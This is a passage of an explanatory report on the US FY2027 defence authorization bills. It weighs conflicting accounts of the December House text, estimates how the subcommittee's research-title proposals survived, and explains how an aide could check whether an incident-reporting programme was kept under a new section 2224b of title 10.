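The House and Senate worked on separate defence bills for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a version that Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls final, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and that differences remained.

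It is unconfirmed whether the incident-reporting programme survived in either version, but the same subcommittee's other proposals give a rough idea of its chances. Of the ten sections the subcommittee drafted for the act's research title, five have identical headings in the December text from the U.S. House of Representatives, though the wording under those headings may have changed. A sixth changed from budget "certification" to budget "guidance", which sounds weaker, and two have no obvious counterpart in that title. The subcommittee's ideas therefore often survived, but negotiators dropped or altered a good many.

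An aide can settle the question by checking whether the title on cyberspace matters adds a section 2224b to title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. If it does, the most important details are whether near misses still count, whether subcontractors can still use the protected channel, and whether DoD must still confirm its fixes before a flawed system stays in use.
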